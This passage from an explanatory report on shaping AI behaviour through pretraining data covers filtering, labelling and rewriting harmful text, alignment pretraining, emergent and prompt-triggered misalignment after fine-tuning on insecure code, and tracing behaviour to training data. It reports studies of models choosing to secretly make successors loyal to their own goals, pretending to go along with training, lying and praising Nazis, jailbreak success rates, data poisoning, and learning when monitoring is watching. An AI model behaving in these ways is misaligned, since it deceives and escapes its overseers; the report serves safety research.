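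In a toy model with four internal dimensions and 12 patterns to represent, the researchers found that a rare pattern was more entangled than the others, and became less so as they added examples of it. By analogy, a model trained on almost no abusive text may store toxicity in a direction that it also uses for something unrelated. The evidence from Olmo-1B is weaker. Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity detected toxicity only about one percentage point more accurately, on average, in the model trained on data that was 25% 4chan. But more of that model's components were especially good at detecting toxicity, which matters because steering acts only on the best ones.

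The 4chan model was also slightly more resistant to an automated attack that searches for text to make a model comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 requests, compared with 46% for the clean model. Without steering, it succeeded on about 80% for both models.

The models were small and trained on little text, and C4 is much cleaner than a typical web crawl. Trillions of tokens of lightly filtered web pages probably already contain plenty of abuse. The experiment is therefore better evidence against removing nearly all toxic text than for adding more.

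### Keeping the text and labelling it

If a model benefits from reading bad text but shouldn't imitate it, a developer can keep the text and label it. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared several methods of this kind and had the most success with conditional training. A classifier scores every sentence in the training data, and the developer inserts a "good" marker before sentences that pass a threshold and a "bad" marker before those that fail. The model learns to predict text given its marker. When people use the model, the developer starts each output with the "good" marker.

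Ordinary pretraining teaches a model the whole mixture of good and bad sentences:

p(sentence) = p(good) × p(sentence | good) + p(bad) × p(sentence | bad)

In conditional training, a classifier marks each sentence as good or bad, and the model learns the two kinds separately, so the developer can ask for only the good kind. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 sentences are toxic and the classifier catches 45 of them without flagging any harmless ones. The model sees 955 sentences marked as good, of which five, or about 0.5%, are toxic. Filtering with the same classifier would leave the same five toxic sentences but remove the other 45, so the model would learn nothing from them.

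The researchers tested the method on models with 124 million parameters, each trained on 3.3 billion tokens. Conditional training cut the average toxicity score of generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It also reduced leaks of personal information and, in models trained on code, violations of a style guide for the programming language Python. Filtering was the best or second-best method for changing behaviour in all three tasks, but it left the model's output furthest from that of GPT-3, a much more capable model used as a reference, on personal information and code style. Conditional training generally preserved ability better, though filtering did best on a test of whether generated programs work.

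Conditional training worked better when it started early. When the researchers trained models in the ordinary way for the first half of the data and switched to conditional training for the second, the score for personal information was 0.0018, compared with 0.0013 when they used conditional training throughout. Models that had the markers from the start also withstood automated attacks better, but the attacks kept getting more effective over ten rounds, with no sign of levelling off.

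Google applied the idea in PaLM 2, a 2023 model, by adding markers to only a fraction of the pretraining data. Korbak and colleagues cite good results for toxicity from that work. Labelling is less suitable for dangerous knowledge in an open-weight model, because the model still learns everything in the text marked as bad, and anyone who runs it can start an output with the marker for bad text.

### Rewriting harmful pages

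In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined labelling, filtering and rewriting. They scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5, using the higher of two classifiers' scores so that they would miss fewer harmful pages. They left pages scoring 0 unchanged. A language model rewrote pages scoring 1 to 3, keeping the facts and explaining why the subject was sensitive. For example, it turned an online image gallery page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.

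Pages scoring 4 or 5 were too harmful to rephrase in this way, so the researchers used them to generate conversations in which an assistant politely refuses a harmful request and explains why. They then turned these conversations into articles like those on educational websites, and they call these articles moral education.

To see what each part contributed, the researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the data and gave them all the same post-training, which included examples of refusal. They then trained the models on school mathematics problems, because even harmless training of this kind can weaken refusals, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

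The model pretrained on raw web text complied with 38.8% of the requests. Restricting the data to pages with a score of 0 raised the rate to 43.8%. The rate fell to 33.6% with the rewritten pages added, to 25.1% with the refusals added, and to 20.0% with the moral education added.

Maini and colleagues conclude that a model trained without harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The results fit this explanation, but keeping only the safest pages also narrowed the range of subjects in the data, which may have made the model worse in other ways. The test also counts how often a model complies, so a model that readily gives useless advice would score badly even if a filter had removed the dangerous knowledge.

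The researchers also inserted a warning marker at random places in harmful passages, at a rate of 5% of their length. While generating an answer, their system estimates how likely each of several possible continuations is to lead to the marker, discards the half most likely to do so, and chooses among the rest. With the markers, the rate of compliance fell to about 8%, compared with about 30% when the researchers introduced them only in post-training.

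The improvement did not reduce scores on standard benchmarks. The paper is less clear about whether the models became too cautious. Its introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness from unnecessary refusals, but its test on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects found no such loss.

### The claim that stories about bad AI produce bad AI

The web also contains many descriptions of AI systems, including films about murderous computers, news about chatbots that lied, and technical essays on how a capable system might deceive its developers. A language model is trained on such material before post-training teaches it to act as an AI assistant, and it may use that material to infer how such an assistant behaves.

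In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (March 2025), Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, argued that a powerful model trained to predict a post about powerful models having bad goals becomes more likely to adopt bad goals itself. He was also concerned that such text could make a model better at getting around the measures meant to monitor and control it. He proposed a series of experiments, beginning with small ones, and urged AI companies to act quickly if the experiments confirmed the effect.

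The idea remains disputed. Turner himself has called it "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. One commenter replied under his post that fine-tuning finished models on such documents had already produced similar evidence, and that the more interesting test would be to scatter them through pretraining data.

### Testing the claim from scratch

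Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, carried out that test. Their team included Kyle O'Brien from the biology-filtering study, and they used the same size of model, 6.9 billion parameters. Each model read 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion in midtraining. The researchers compared five versions of the data:

- the unfiltered text;
- the same text with most discussion of AI removed;
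- the unfiltered text plus generated documents about AI systems that behave badly;
- the unfiltered text plus generated documents about AI systems that behave well;
- the filtered text plus the documents about good behaviour.

The filter used lists of terms. It removed any document containing a name such as HAL 9000 or OpenAI, or a technical term such as "large language model". It also removed documents that mentioned an AI system, robot or similar entity together with a word such as "kills" or "dangerous". In total, it removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including many harmless ones about software, biology and the military. The researchers refilled the dataset by repeating some of the remaining documents.

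To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on writing about AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers two actions. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The second choice is misaligned, meaning it serves aims the developers do not want. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, other models generated about 2,800 documents describing an AI system that makes the aligned choice in a similar situation, and about as many describing one that makes the misaligned choice. No such documents were generated for the other 1,503 questions, which were based on textbooks. The generated text made up about 1% of the training data of the models trained on it.

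The next table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, before and after post-training. The last column is for models instructed to be "helpful, honest, and harmless".

| Pretraining data | Article questions, before | Textbook questions, before | Article questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, plus bad examples | 51% | 40% | 21% |
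| Unfiltered, plus good examples | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Filtered, plus good examples | 4% | 4% | 7% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect. On the article questions, they reduced misaligned choices by 36 percentage points, compared with 14 for filtering. The improvement carried over to the textbook questions, so the model had not just memorised answers to particular scenarios. Once the good examples were in the data, filtering reduced the rate of misaligned choices by only another five points when measured before post-training, and by two when measured afterwards. Without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the post-trained model with both treatments did slightly worse than the one with good examples alone.

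A calculation that does not come from the paper suggests why adding good examples may work better than deleting bad ones. Suppose a model's predictions about how AI behaves depend on the ratio of good to bad examples in its training data, which contains 100 of each. Deleting 90 bad examples leaves 10 in 110, and adding 900 good ones leaves 100 in 1,100, so about 9% are bad in both cases. But generating 900 examples is much easier than finding 90% of the bad ones in a web crawl, especially without also deleting good ones. Tice and colleagues used a filter that removed both kinds, so the filtered model's training data included little about how an AI system should act in a difficult situation. Many of the generated documents, by contrast, described a system that considers the harmful choice and explains why it rejects it.

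### What survived later training

All five models went through the same post-training, on about 2.15 million example conversations followed by roughly 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, the model with good examples still chose the misaligned action 25 percentage points less often than the unfiltered one. The researchers then trained the models on another 728 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice questions, which barely changed how often they chose the misaligned action.

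The good examples can also be added late. The researchers trained the finished unfiltered model on another billion tokens, half of them about well-behaved AI. Before post-training, it chose the misaligned action on only 1% of the article questions. After post-training, with the same instruction as in the table, the rate was 9%, as low as when good examples were present throughout pretraining. The half-billion tokens of good examples are less than 0.1% of the model's training text. A developer could therefore try several versions of the documents without repeating all of pretraining, which would cost about 35,000 dollars each time even for a model this small.

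Adding the same amount of text about misbehaving AI in the final stretch of training raised the rate to 74% before post-training and 43% afterwards, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. This is the study's clearest evidence for Turner's worry, though no developer would deliberately put such a high concentration of this text there.

The researchers call this method alignment pretraining. It lowered average scores on seven standard tests from 49% to 45% for the model given good examples throughout training, and to 47% for the models given them late. Scores on most of the tests changed little, but the score on one about everyday physical common sense fell from 66% to 55%.

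### Reasons for doubt

The evidence that ordinary web text makes models misaligned is much weaker than the evidence that good examples help. A model choosing at random between two options would pick the misaligned one half the time. The unfiltered model picked it 45% of the time, which is close to chance, and was the model most affected by the order of the options. It may have failed to form a clear expectation of how AI systems behave, rather than learned that they behave badly. The filtered model was further from chance, so its lower rate suggests that the removed text had some influence. But the filter removed neutral and technical writing along with the stories about dangerous AI, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered.

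The results for the bad examples are also confusing. When they were present throughout pretraining, they raised the rate by only six points on the article questions and had almost no effect on the textbook ones. After post-training, that model was less misaligned than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation as for the 4chan experiment, that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to correct later. But the model's rate had already begun to fall early in midtraining, when its training data still contained the same proportion of bad examples. The researchers have no clear explanation for this.

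The good examples also described the same kinds of situation as the test, often in short, direct articles. Training instead on public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind and loyal AI companion did not produce a similar improvement, even though the novels contained more tokens than the articles used in midtraining. Fiction may spend too many words on plot and scenery, or a model of this size may be unable to apply lessons from a story to a decision about its own successor. The articles also had little effect on most of the traits in a personality questionnaire. The method seems to change behaviour in the kinds of situation the documents describe, which is useful for precise control but does not give a model a good character.

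Other developers have reached similar rates without it. With the same instruction, OLMo 2, a model of about the same size from the Allen Institute for AI, chose the misaligned action on 8% of the article questions, and Olmo 3 did so on 13%. Both had much more training than the models in the study. Safety examples were a small part of the study's post-training. They mostly concerned misuse by people, such as requests for toxic or dangerous material, rather than deception or power-seeking by the model. More suitable post-training might have closed much of the gap. The researchers reply that good examples could still give post-training a better starting point, since a model that already has bad aims might pretend to go along with later training to protect them. They did not test this.

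*Alignment Pretraining* was a poster at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026, but each of its models came from a single training run. Its short multiple-choice questions measure which action a model selects. The models weren't capable enough for longer tests in which a system uses tools and has real opportunities to deceive someone. The good examples also didn't protect the models against later fine-tuning on harmful advice, which made all of the main versions broadly misaligned.

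None of this gives people who write about AI risk much reason to stop. A developer can leave their essays in the training data and add text about well-behaved systems, which worked better in the experiment than removing the essays. Filtering makes more sense for the other part of Turner's concern, that a model might learn how to evade control. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed writing about how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching. Such writing has its own vocabulary, so a classifier has a fair chance of finding it.

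## Predicting and tracing what a dataset teaches

When Tice and colleagues added documents about badly behaved AI to the pretraining data, the post-trained model was less misaligned than one trained without those documents, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why. A developer who can't predict what a model will learn from a dataset doesn't control the model, even after choosing every document in the dataset. Developers can try to forecast a dataset's effect before training, or trace an unwanted behaviour back to its source afterwards.

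### How a shortcut can beat the intended solution

Developers choose the data and can test the behaviour, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues stress how little anyone understands of the internal structure that connects the two. Even data that single out the intended behaviour as the best solution may not be enough. The researchers draw on singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, which studies an idealised learner that weighs every possible parameter setting by how well it explains the data. For a solution with average loss L after n examples, the theory gives approximately:

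penalty = n × L + λ × log n

The learner favors the solution with the smaller penalty, n × loss + λ × log n, where n is the number of training examples and λ measures the solution's complexity. λ is low when many nearby parameter settings work about equally well. Suppose a shortcut's loss is 0.001 higher than the intended solution's, but its λ is 100 lower. The learner favors the shortcut while 0.001 × n is less than 100 × log n, or up to about 1.4 million examples. With more data it switches to the intended solution, but a developer has no simple way to tell whether training has reached that point.

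Real training does not work exactly like this idealised learner. In one small experiment the researchers cite, models moved from a simpler solution to a more complex one, as the theory predicts. But the simpler solution was the one that worked on new examples, and the more complex one had memorised the training data. The theory therefore makes the worry about shortcuts plausible but does not show that shortcuts are common in language models.

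Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that nobody knows how post-training changes a model's internal structure, or whether the structures that produce good behaviour are more fragile in new situations than those that produce its abilities.

The researchers concede that the subject may be too hard to understand in enough detail. They counter the view that trial and error will be enough with the example of steam engines, which engineers built by tinkering until accidents at higher pressures made a theory of heat necessary. The comparison is a good reason to study the problem, but it doesn't show that trial and error will fail for AI.

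### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found an effect of training data that was hard to foresee. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with an answer whose code contained a security flaw. The user had not asked for the flaw, and the answer did not mention it. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

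They also trained models on two control datasets, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment. A filter that examined only the code would treat the second dataset the same as the harmful one, although their effects were very different.

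Betley and colleagues suggested that the stated purpose mattered because it explained the insecure code without implying bad intentions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI later looked for those implied intentions inside GPT-4o. They compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning with a sparse autoencoder, the tool Rathi and Radford used to find medical features, and found ten features that strongly affected misalignment. The most important was usually active on text in which morally questionable characters speak. Increasing its activity made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

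On this account, a model learns during pretraining to write in the voices of many kinds of character, including malicious ones. When fine-tuning rewards insecure code, the model can easily lower the loss by making a malicious character more active, and the character's other habits come with it. The same thing happened when the researchers trained GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

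Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, offer a complementary explanation. They added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every insecure-code training example, then tested the model without it. Broad misalignment fell sharply, though the model still wrote insecure code. The researchers think the instruction made the bad answers less surprising, so training put less pressure on the model to change in general. To see how this could work, consider a simplified case in which a model chooses between a good and a bad answer and gives the bad one probability p. Training on the bad answer pushes the model's preference toward it with a strength proportional to 1 − p. An instruction that raises p from 0.1 to 0.8 reduces that factor from 0.9 to 0.2.

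Training text doesn't have to be harmful to cause emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues also produced it with answers that expressed unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. A filter for dangerous or toxic text would not remove these answers. The researchers suggest that the model still treated them as a sign of bad intentions, but they acknowledge that they can't fully explain the effect.

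### Good behaviour that depends on the prompt

Models can also seem unaffected by bad training data until a prompt resembles that data. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers, then asked them unrelated questions, such as how to make a quick buck, both with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python text. For models trained on the teaching dataset, the altered prompt instead mentioned preparing materials for a class.

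| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, prompt resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful answers | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful answers | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful answers | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful answers | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
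| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The last row qualifies the result of the original control experiment. Stating a legitimate purpose greatly reduced the effect but did not remove it, at least in GPT-4.1. GPT-4o, trained on the same data, gave misaligned answers to only 0.3% of the class-related prompts.

A topic can work the same way as a format. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned.

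Later training can hide the problem too. Wang and colleagues found that 35 short training steps on secure code almost eliminated misalignment in their tests, but those tests did not use prompts of this kind. After Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful examples, it behaved well on ordinary prompts but still gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of prompts with the Python instruction. That rate is low, and a large improvement, but a developer who tested only ordinary prompts would think the problem was gone.

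Internal measurements may give earlier warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad health advice, misaligned answers appeared once a quarter of the advice was bad, while for code it took three quarters. The feature for malicious characters became noticeably more active when only 5% of either dataset was bad. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. But both studies looked for a kind of misbehaviour that researchers already knew about.

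### Forecasting with small models

Most forecasts come from proxy models and depend on the assumption that the dataset that works best for a small model will also work best at full size. The scores can change with size, as long as the ranking stays the same. Datakit's 1,000 or so experiments rely on this assumption. It failed for Microsoft, whose science and code mixtures switched ranks at a larger size.

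*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites further cases. In studies of models with 125 million to 7 billion parameters, rankings by proxy models and quality classifiers disagreed with other measures of how useful the text was. In studies whose largest models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, filtered text worked better at first, but unfiltered text overtook it after the filtered text had been repeated too many times.

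Chai and Xiong's formula for repetition shows how that can happen. The following example is a calculation, not a published result, and it applies the formula far beyond the model sizes they tested. Suppose a strict filter leaves 1 trillion tokens and a loose one leaves 4 trillion, and that the strict dataset gives a loss 0.010 bits per byte lower when no text is repeated. A proxy with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens needs no repetition, so its loss is lower with the strict dataset. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens must go through the strict dataset four times. The repetition adds about 0.012 to its loss, so its loss is about 0.002 lower with the loose dataset.

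The developer can correct for this by shrinking the dataset along with the model, because the penalty depends only on the number of passes and the ratio of parameters to distinct tokens. A proxy with 1 billion parameters, trained for four passes over 5 billion tokens of the strict dataset, has the same penalty, 0.012, and gives the right ranking.

Shrinking the dataset can't correct for near-copies in the same way. If a source contains 100 versions of each text, a random 0.5% sample contains, on average, half a version of each. The proxy would rarely train on the same material twice, but the full-size model would train on it 100 times in every pass. A similar problem may have misled Microsoft about its science mixture.

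Proxies are less useful for abilities that small models don't have. If every proxy scores near chance on a difficult test, developers can't tell from the scores which dataset would help a larger model pass it. Behaviour is also hard to predict, because similar models can respond differently to the same data. The teaching dataset had a much larger effect on GPT-4.1 than on GPT-4o, so a developer using GPT-4o as the proxy would have expected almost no problem.

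Developers can also test a dataset on the large model near the end of training, which Matlin and colleagues mention as a way to check a finding before a larger run. This avoids the change in model size, but it measures how useful the data are to a model that has already learned a great deal, and the same text might have a different effect at the start of training.

### Estimating the influence of one document

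If a finished model behaves badly, a developer may want to know which training documents caused it. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. The most direct method is to retrain the model without an example and compare the results, but no developer could do this for every example.

Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. They ask how the model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the standard formula:

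influence of z on φ = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here z is the training example and θ is the model's parameters. The behaviour φ must be measurable, such as the probability the model assigns to a particular toxic answer. The gradient ∇L(z, θ) measures how much the loss on z changes when each parameter changes slightly, and ∇φ(θ) measures the same for the behaviour. The Hessian matrix H describes how sharply the loss on all the training data curves around the current parameters. Where it curves sharply, changing a parameter would quickly raise the loss on the other data, so one example can't move that parameter far.

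If a model has a single parameter, with H = 2, a loss gradient of 0.4 and a behaviour gradient of −3, giving the example a small extra weight ε moves the parameter by −0.4ε/2 = −0.2ε. The behaviour then changes by −3 × −0.2ε = 0.6ε, so the influence is 0.6. If φ measures toxicity, the example makes the model more toxic.

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 7 billion parameters it has 49 billion billion entries, far too many to store. In 2023 Grosse and colleagues made the method practical for large language models with an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats the model's layers separately and builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two small matrices, one for the signals entering the layer and one for the gradients at its output. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces about 280 trillion entries with about 34 million, plus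 a comparatively small correction.

Influence functions describe small changes, but developers usually want to delete many documents at once. If two documents teach the same fact, each has a low influence because the other remains when it is removed, but removing both could keep the model from learning the fact. Matlin and colleagues point out that adding up the influence scores of individual documents does not generally give the effect of removing the group.

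### Cost and accuracy

Influence functions also tend to find training examples that share the test question's words rather than its meaning. Kowal and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple word matching found the source of a fact at least as well as influence functions did. They instead start with a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a general trait, such as evil or flattery, and look for the examples that push the model in that direction. They also tested two quicker methods that skip most of the calculation. The table gives the time each method needed for 1,000 training examples.

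| Method | What it measures | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Estimated effect on chosen test answers | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Estimated effect on the trait | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | How much more of the trait the training answer has than the model's own answer | 142 |
| Vector filter | How strongly the training example itself expresses the trait | 57 |

At these speeds, one copy of the setup would take about 690 years to score Datakit's 18.71 billion documents with influence functions, or 34 years with the vector filter. A company could divide the work among a thousand copies and finish in about eight months with influence functions, or 12 days with the filter. For a post-training set of a million examples, one copy would take about two weeks with influence functions, or 16 hours with the filter.

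To check the rankings, the researchers fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on datasets in which half the examples were normal and half were bad, such as insecure code or bad medical advice. They then removed the examples with the highest scores and trained again. Every method reduced the bad behaviour. Concept Influence worked best, and the quick methods often matched influence functions. But half of each dataset was bad, and finding bad examples there is much easier than finding a few among millions.

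Deleting documents has been less effective at correcting pretraining data. Matlin and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Coalson and colleagues traced the toxic output of a 160-million-parameter model to its training data, 1 billion tokens of web text. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on that output reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%.

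Some documents had scored high because they contained toxic passages, and others because they contained common function words or a few unusual words in harmless passages. The researchers adjusted the scores for harmless text and picked out dense clusters of high-scoring tokens, about 2% of the total. Penalising the model for learning these tokens during pretraining made it between four and ten times less toxic. As in Rathi and Radford's experiments, working with tokens was much more precise than removing whole documents. The same tokens also worked for larger models, with up to 1 billion parameters, but those models used the same text, so the result doesn't show that the method would find the right tokens in a new dataset.

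*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes a method that trains one copy of the model toward an output and another away from it, then compares how well the two copies predict each training example. This avoids computing a gradient for every example. The paper reports strong agreement with models retrained from scratch. Checking against retrained models is expensive. The check in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, took about 5,700 processor-hours, or roughly $23,000 at $4 an hour.

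The choice of attribution method can also affect the result. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single type of method may give an incomplete view, and that someone could pick the type that supports the claim they prefer. A developer who wants to show that a particular dataset did or did not cause a behavior would need scores from more than one type of method, and preferably a retrained model.

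### Can developers find the data behind a bad behaviour?

In *AI is centralizing by default; let's not make it worse*, Pope claims that developers can trace harmful behaviour to the data that caused it. The best support for this claim comes from post-training. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies Tülu 3, whose developers published all 940,000 of its example conversations. The paper's tracing tool, TURF, uses descriptions of text rather than gradients. A language model lists ten features of each request and ten of each answer. Given an unwanted answer, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar answer features in the training data, then counts the features that recur in the requests paired with those answers.

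Tülu 3 sometimes wrote computer code when a user asked an ordinary question in formal language, though nobody had meant to teach it that association. TURF found that 831 of the 1,000 matches came from requests with highly formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate", for example, appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, 85% of them in a single programming dataset.

In another case, Tülu 3 sometimes denied true statements, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The researchers suspected about 250 training examples that corrected false claims of the same form, such as the claim that James Watt invented the airplane. They confirmed this by retraining the model, which denied fewer true statements when they removed these examples or added others in which the claim was true. The original examples were all accurate, so a check for errors would not have found the problem.

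These results support Pope when the developer has the whole of a dataset this size and knows which behaviour to look for. But the study traced behaviour only to example answers, not to reinforcement learning. For pretraining, Coalson and colleagues' experiment suggests that a tool can identify influential documents and still not give the developer a useful list of documents to delete. Their more precise method worked much better, but they tested it on a small model and a dataset thousands of times smaller than a modern one.

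A description of the text may also miss some causes. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that subliminal learning can pass on misalignment as well as a fondness for cats, even after researchers delete numbers with sinister associations from the teacher model's lists. TURF would find nothing suspicious in such a list, though a gradient-based method might still flag it.

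Tracing a behaviour to its training data can begin only after someone notices it, which may take a long time if it appears only in conversations about a narrow topic, such as fishing. Outsiders can also plant text in web corpora, and a small number of documents can be enough to change how a model behaves.

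## What AI companies disclose about their filtering, and who can check it

Tracing a behaviour to its source, or checking what a filter removed, requires the training data. For most large models, only the developer has that data, and everyone else depends on what the company publishes. When O'Brien and colleagues announced their biology study in August 2025, they noted that some companies reported filtering for safety, but that none had described their methods, how much text they removed, or the measured effect on the model's abilities.

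### What the companies have published

OpenAI has said what it filters out of its training data, though less clearly over time. In its system card for GPT-4o, a report on the model's safety, OpenAI said it filtered out hateful content, violence, child sexual abuse material and information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It used its Moderation API, which detects harmful text, along with other classifiers. OpenAI added that filtering can't deal with harms that depend on context, and that most of its effective safety work therefore came after pretraining.

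OpenAI later reused the weapons filters for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), the company's study of how people might misuse these models, reports that OpenAI also roughly halved several biology-related datasets. Halving a dataset makes its subjects rarer but doesn't eliminate them, and the effect is hard to judge without knowing how large the datasets were.

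In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI described "rigorous filtering" and classifiers for harmful content. The training data section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, which names only personal information as a target. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI attributes part of Astra's improved alignment to the composition of the pretraining data, but its overview doesn't explain what changed.

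Anthropic has published more about a filtering experiment than about how it filters data for its products. Chen and colleagues described their classifiers and measured the effect of filtering on models trained for research. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, a commercial model, Anthropic says only that it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods", such as deduplication. Filtering may also be a poor way to limit some of the abilities that worry the company. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 attributes the model's hacking skills to its general abilities rather than targeted training, so deleting text about hacking might leave much of the skill in place.

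Microsoft has disclosed both how it filtered web pages and how many it removed. According to its technical report on MAI-Thinking-1, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company crawled about 1.2 trillion pages. Block lists for adult and pirate sites, together with Microsoft's general policy, reduced these to 794 billion, about a third fewer. But the purpose was not to remove dangerous knowledge, and page counts don't show how the filters changed the model.

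Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 also describes filtering, including the removal of duplicates, personal information, and sites with unsafe or adult content, according to Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann's *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026). Some other developers publish almost nothing about their filtering. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling, an open-weight model released in July 2026, on 45 trillion tokens. In the model's data documentation, where Willison found "almost nothing of interest", the company mainly states that the data came from the open internet, public repositories and third parties.

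O'Brien and colleagues' observation still largely holds in late 2026. None of these documents gives all three of the method, the amount of data removed and the effect for a filter that kept dangerous knowledge out of a released model. The researchers suggest that companies stay silent to protect themselves from competitors and copyright lawsuits.

### Filtering and the decision to release weights

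A filter matters most when a company is about to publish a model's weights, since the company can't recall them. OpenAI based its case for releasing gpt-oss on a test of the model rather than on its filters. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company trained the larger model further, as an attacker would, to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. An internal safety group concluded that even this version did not reach the "High" level of risk in OpenAI's safety framework.

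OpenAI also compared the version of gpt-oss it had deliberately trained to be more dangerous with other companies' open models. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, at least one of those models came close to that version without such training, so OpenAI argued that releasing gpt-oss would add little danger.

The first test suits a filtered model because it includes an attempt to restore the missing knowledge. But OpenAI published no comparison with an unfiltered gpt-oss, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the filters contributed to the result. The second argument would apply equally to a model with no filters, and it becomes easier to make each time another company releases a more capable open model.

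The debate over open-weight models intensified in July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had come close to the best American systems. Dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed an open letter against government restrictions on open weights, but Anthropic did not.

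Amodei set out Anthropic's position on 27 July. He opposes a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, is released. He rejects the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to deploy.

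The post does not mention filtering pretraining data. The only technique Amodei names as promising for open weights is modular training (the GRAM method), which lets a developer delete knowledge of a subject from a finished model. AE Studio (2026), which developed the method with Anthropic, claimed in a press release that the removal held even when simulated attackers tried to train the knowledge back in. The paper's claims are more cautious, and its experiments tested only mild retraining.

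Amodei's proposal would require a developer to show that its model is safe enough, by whatever means, but not to filter anything or publish its filters. This avoids arguments about methods, but the outcome depends heavily on how hard the testers try. Someone testing the filtered protein models as released would have found them weak on viruses, but 80 dollars of further training would have shown that result to be misleading. Amodei also says the testing would have to be global to work, and so would need China's agreement.

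### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025 and calls it a "common minimal baseline". Developers must already publish a summary for models that entered the EU market after 2 August 2025 and have until August 2027 to do so for older models, as Maynard explains in an article on the rule.

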